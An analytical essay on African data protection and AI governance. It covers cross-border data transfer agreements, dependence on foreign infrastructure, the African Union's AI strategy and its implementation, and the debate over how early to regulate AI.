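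The history of the Malabo Convention also supports her position. The convention took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to come into force, and Akana and King'ori say this delay has limited its influence.

### Agreements between pairs of regulators

Akuetteh proposed starting with the principles that national laws already share, which she called the "low-hanging fruits". Her example was a memorandum of understanding between the regulators of Mauritius and South Africa on moving data between the two countries. She said it would be easier for Ghana to approach Senegal, Mauritius or South Africa individually than to bring every country together at once. The African Union Commission, which runs the AU's daily business, could encourage such agreements until they formed a network. She saw no need to wait until all 55 countries had data protection laws.

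This approach could produce results early, but it does not scale well, because linking every pair of the 37 authorities that CIPIT counted as operational would take 666 agreements. Such a memorandum is also usually a promise to cooperate, and it cannot override either country's law on sending data abroad. Countries with strong regulators would probably find partners first, and those without a regulator would have nobody to sign an agreement.

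African regulators are drafting a common template for data transfers. Kavaarpuo, who runs Ghana's Data Protection Commission, chairs a working group on transfers within NADPA, the regulators' network. AIthropology Lab's *Radar — Accra and the struggle to build African AI* (2026) reports that he described its work at an AI summit in Accra in September 2026. The options include adequacy decisions, like the one Mauritius sought from the EU; standard contract clauses that a sender and a recipient can sign; certification; binding rules for transfers within a corporate group; and special permission for riskier data. If NADPA's members adopt the model, two regulators could reuse its text instead of negotiating from scratch.

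Another speaker in Accra, Reginald Ankrah, gave an example of the problems that doing nothing can cause. Institutions in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had worked together on a health system, but it ran into incompatible rules when it crossed the border. Ankrah argued that developers can change a model very quickly, while the rules on using data change slowly.

At the same AI summit, Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries that wants a single digital market, said "We need coordination, not uniformity". AIthropology Lab's *Accra, nea efi dan no mu ba abɔnten* (2026) took the quotation from the Ghana News Agency. Akuetteh applied this idea to digital laws in general. It now has supporters in AI policy too, though there is no evidence that Quaye got it from Akuetteh.

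According to Africa Digital Rights Hub, the moderator of a panel that included Akuetteh at the 2023 summit went further, suggesting a supranational body like the EU, to which countries would give up some sovereignty. But the panel expected political integration to be gradual and saw more immediate promise in practical projects such as a shared African payment system.

### Technology owned elsewhere

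In the University of Oxford interview, Akuetteh recalled someone wondering whether it was too late for Africa to claim any digital resource as its own. She found the idea painful but realistic. She said people on the continent mainly consume platforms and services from elsewhere, and that most of the infrastructure isn't in Africa. She wanted Africa to find a niche that doesn't rely solely on AI technology it doesn't own, but admitted she didn't know where to start.

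Figures on data centres and undersea cables support Akuetteh's position. Africa has close to a fifth of the world's people and about 0.6% of its data centre capacity, according to AIthropology Lab. Its connections to data centres abroad are also fragile. On 14 March 2024 a single incident off Côte d'Ivoire knocked out four undersea cables and disrupted the internet in 13 African countries.

Ghana's government has begun to treat this dependence as a security problem. In October 2026 George, the communications minister, said he had seen analysts in ministers' offices enter classified material into ChatGPT and Claude. *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026) reports that he plans to spend $250 million on infrastructure and computing capacity and $20 million on seed money for an AI fund. The investment would also support a national language model. A Ghanaian model would reduce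 the leaks only if the analysts chose to use it. A rule about what officials may type into a chatbot would be quicker and far cheaper.

Local ownership of data is not enough either. *'Not Even a Producer of Data'* (Whitehead, 2026) quotes the researcher Yves Kokou, who argued that African countries should not settle for consuming AI or even for producing the data behind it. Naa Adoley Azu of the Institute for AI Policy and Governance made the related point in Accra that a data centre on national soil does not give a country control if its institutions cannot audit what happens inside or stop a particular use.

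One project discussed in Accra suggests a possible niche. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs described a system that uses drones to detect pests on cashew trees, developed with Ghana's agriculture ministry, the German development agency GIZ and farming communities. The farmers received the finished tool free, along with training, instead of being paid for each piece of data. The project needed local knowledge and farmers' cooperation, which a large foreign developer would not easily have. But one example can't show that such projects would make a continent less dependent, and they may still run on imported hardware.

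Kavaarpuo wants foreign companies to have a real presence in the countries where they operate. He told the Accra summit that a regulator can then control access to the market, decide what kinds of data enter a model and examine how its decisions affect people. Governments could also use their purchasing to demand systems they can audit and replace, which is close to Akuetteh's advice on contracts. AIthropology Lab reports that Kavaarpuo separately warned that no African regulator could alone control the power technology companies now hold over communications, cloud services, digital identity, payments and AI models.

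Those two views are compatible only if countries coordinate. Each country might require companies to open a local office so that it can hold large foreign ones accountable. But a Ghanaian start-up can't afford an office in every African capital, as a global company can, so such rules could keep African firms out of their neighbours' markets.

### What the AfCFTA keynote would mean for a small AI company

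According to the Africa Digital Rights Hub's summary of her December 2023 keynote on AfCFTA, Akuetteh named four areas for action: harmonising data protection laws, creating mechanisms for cross-border data flows, building trust frameworks and certification systems, and helping small firms that struggle to comply. She also called for simpler laws, sector guidelines, practical compliance tools, and products with data protection built in.

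None of this was specifically about AI, but it would matter to, for example, a small firm in Accra that sells clinics a model for reading chest X-rays and wants to expand to Abidjan. Harmonised laws would let the firm adapt its existing privacy documents for Côte d'Ivoire instead of paying a lawyer to write new ones. A data transfer mechanism, such as standard contract clauses, would let it send Ivorian scans to its server in Accra without negotiating separate terms for each clinic.

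Certification would help a start-up win customers. A clinic cannot easily check how the start-up handles patients' records, but it could rely on a certificate from an approved auditor. However, an audit that is easily affordable for a multinational could cost a six-person firm a month's revenue, so certification helps small firms only if governments keep it cheap or subsidise it.

Akuetteh did not ask for small firms to be exempt. This matters for AI because a six-person firm can build a system that handles a million patients' records. A sensible simplification would cut paperwork, for instance with a short impact assessment template, but keep the duty to secure those records. Firms that handle little sensitive data could face fewer requirements. The panel after the keynote suggested that data protection authorities and sector regulators jointly write scaled-down requirements.

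Sector guidelines would cover details that a general statute leaves open. A health guideline could specify how thoroughly to remove patients' identities from scans before training a model on them, and how long to keep the originals. Because lending and farming would have their own guidelines, the firm would not have to work out which general rules matter for X-rays. Practical tools could include a checklist for selling in another AfCFTA country.

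To build in data protection from the design stage, a firm would collect only the details the model needs and remove names before training. This takes time at the start, but it is usually cheaper than later having to remove the influence of records the firm had no right to use, which may require retraining the model.

Akuetteh also suggested exploring digital free zones, areas within particular countries where firms would operate under a data protection compliance framework. The X-ray company could then process scans from several countries in one zone. The idea needs more detail, because zones competing for business might relax their checks.

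### What the African Union's strategy asks for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) says a crucial first step in governing AI is to enact and fully implement laws on data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition and several other subjects. It then recommends that governments amend those laws where necessary and look for gaps in existing law, such as missing standards for buying AI systems and for approving AI as a medical device.

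The strategy also recommends independent national institutions to oversee AI, enforce standards and give people a way to seek redress. At the continental level, an ethics board would review proposals for new large-scale systems that could significantly affect African societies, and a separate advisory board would help governments. Its other recommendations include public registers of AI systems in use, an instrument on cross-border data transfers for AI, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

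The African Union divided the work on its AI strategy into phases that run until 2030. The first, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts only in 2028.

The African Union's AI strategy overlaps substantially with Akuetteh's positions, although she has made no known public comment on it and may not endorse it. Both start from existing law and support independent oversight and data protection by design. They differ on institutions and sequence. The strategy adds new AI bodies, which she has not publicly requested, and leaves open whether data protection authorities would be the national overseers. It also proposes a continental instrument for data transfers, whereas she would begin with pairs of regulators.

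Akuetteh's main demand regarding continental plans was that governments carry them out. In the Oxford interview, she said that frameworks on data, interoperability and digital transformation sounded promising but that the next five years should be about moving beyond rhetoric.

### What governments have done since 2024

Much of the visible activity has produced more documents and meetings. The African Union's development agency published an AI roadmap in February 2025. Yilma and Wodajo (2025) write in *Strategy as Governance* that it offers only high-level recommendations on governance. People from more than 40 African countries attended a policy dialogue in 2025, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*. In April 2025, almost every AU member signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, pledging a scientific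 panel and a fund with a target of 60 billion dollars.

The fund's progress is hard to judge. Quaye said in Accra that 18.7 billion dollars of AI financing had already been secured in Africa, but AIthropology Lab found no public breakdown of the figure. The Africa AI Council began in November 2025 with 15 members, seven of them ministers and eight from business, universities and elsewhere. It is a Smart Africa project, not one of the boards the African Union planned. It is unclear whether the AU has set up its own advisory board, which the strategy scheduled for 2025 or 2026.

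Yilma and Wodajo think the strategy was never mainly a plan for governing AI. They quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of the AU Commission, telling ministers in July 2024 that it would serve as one of Africa's "advocacy instruments" in negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact. The drafters wrote most of it in a few months, and it sets out no clear path from strategy to legislation. By late 2025 Yilma and Wodajo had found AI bills only in Morocco and Ethiopia. Ethiopia's draft largely follows the EU AI Act. It lists banned systems and includes criminal penalties. Kenya's bill followed in 2026.

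This criticism is persuasive about the strategy's origins but a little harsh about its results. The EU took six years to get from its first AI strategy in 2018 to the AI Act in 2024, so two years without a continental law is not a failure. A slow start on national data protection laws would be more worrying, because the strategy makes them the first step and most countries already have one to enforce.

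Poor infrastructure may hold the strategy back more than legal limits do. Turobov (2025) questions whether the African Union can achieve its AI ambitions when nearly 600 million people lack electricity and fibre connections do not reach 300 million. Those shortages make it harder to build AI in Africa, but they do not stop lenders and governments from using systems built elsewhere, so the strategy's protections are needed before the shortages are fixed.

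### Whether rules should wait for benefits

Bitange Ndemo, a former permanent secretary in Kenya's information ministry, has argued that governments should show people the benefits of AI before imposing complex rules. Meta has also warned African governments against over-regulation. The argument is persuasive in a country with few AI firms, where a detailed law would impose costs immediately while its drafters were still guessing at the harms.

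According to Africa Digital Rights Hub, the generative AI panel at Akuetteh's 2023 summit similarly concluded that people did not yet know how to use the technology and that adding rules would limit what it could do. Meta's regional head of privacy policy was one of the panellists, though the merged summary does not show who made the point. The panel also presented Meta's five principles for responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency, as an example for the industry. Such principles are useful, but a company can change its own, and Meta has an interest in lighter regulation after its dispute with Nigeria's regulator.

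Advocates of a rights-based approach reply that the people an AI system harms often don't benefit from it. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to make AI compatible with the African Charter and keep it under human control. Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad*, a civil society reading of the AU strategy, argued that Africans should both gain from AI and be protected from its harms. Whitehead (2026), in *'Who Is Accountable When They Cause Harm'*, reports that a speaker at a summit in Ghana in September 2026 argued that states must settle who is responsible when AI damages an election, as well as whether to use it. An election is a good example because showing AI's benefits first would not help voters after a manipulated result.

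Kenya's experience with Worldcoin, a digital identity project that collected people's biometric data, shows the risk of letting companies move first. Research summarised by Yilma and Wodajo found that the company used strategies to avoid regulatory scrutiny and committed several breaches of Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act. The case also weakens the idea that protection requires a complex new AI law, because the Act already covered what Worldcoin did. Enforcing the Act would have met the rights advocates' demand without imposing the kind of rules Ndemo opposes.

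Akuetteh's keynote fits this middle position. She wanted simpler laws for small firms, but she also listed ineffective enforcement of data protection law among the obstacles to digital trade. The theme of her organisation's 2025 summit was the same balance.

Akuetteh was on a panel titled "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa: Privacy Paradox" at the African data protection authorities' 2025 conference in Nigeria, with representatives of Meta, Google and GIZ. Nwosu describes the session as a call for stronger, harmonised rules that also protect privacy, but reports nothing Akuetteh said, so her place on the panel is not evidence of her position on AI rules.

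Ghana's minister has taken a position close to the middle one. In September 2026, George said that governments should regulate AI's risks and harms without blocking low-risk trials, according to AIthropology Lab, relaying Ghana News Agency coverage. He also told a ministerial meeting in Doha that developers must build security and safety into AI systems from the design stage (The New Statesman, *Samuel Nartey George calls for security-first digital deployment*, 2026). Akuetteh gave start-ups similar advice in 2023.

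It is hard to decide which trials are low-risk. A lender testing a new scoring model on a few hundred people may consider the experiment small, but a trader whom the model rejects could lose her season's stock. A sandbox, which both the 2023 panel and the African Union's strategy recommend, could require an employee to review every refusal during the trial. The regulator could then compare the model's decisions with the employee's before letting the lender use the model on everyone.
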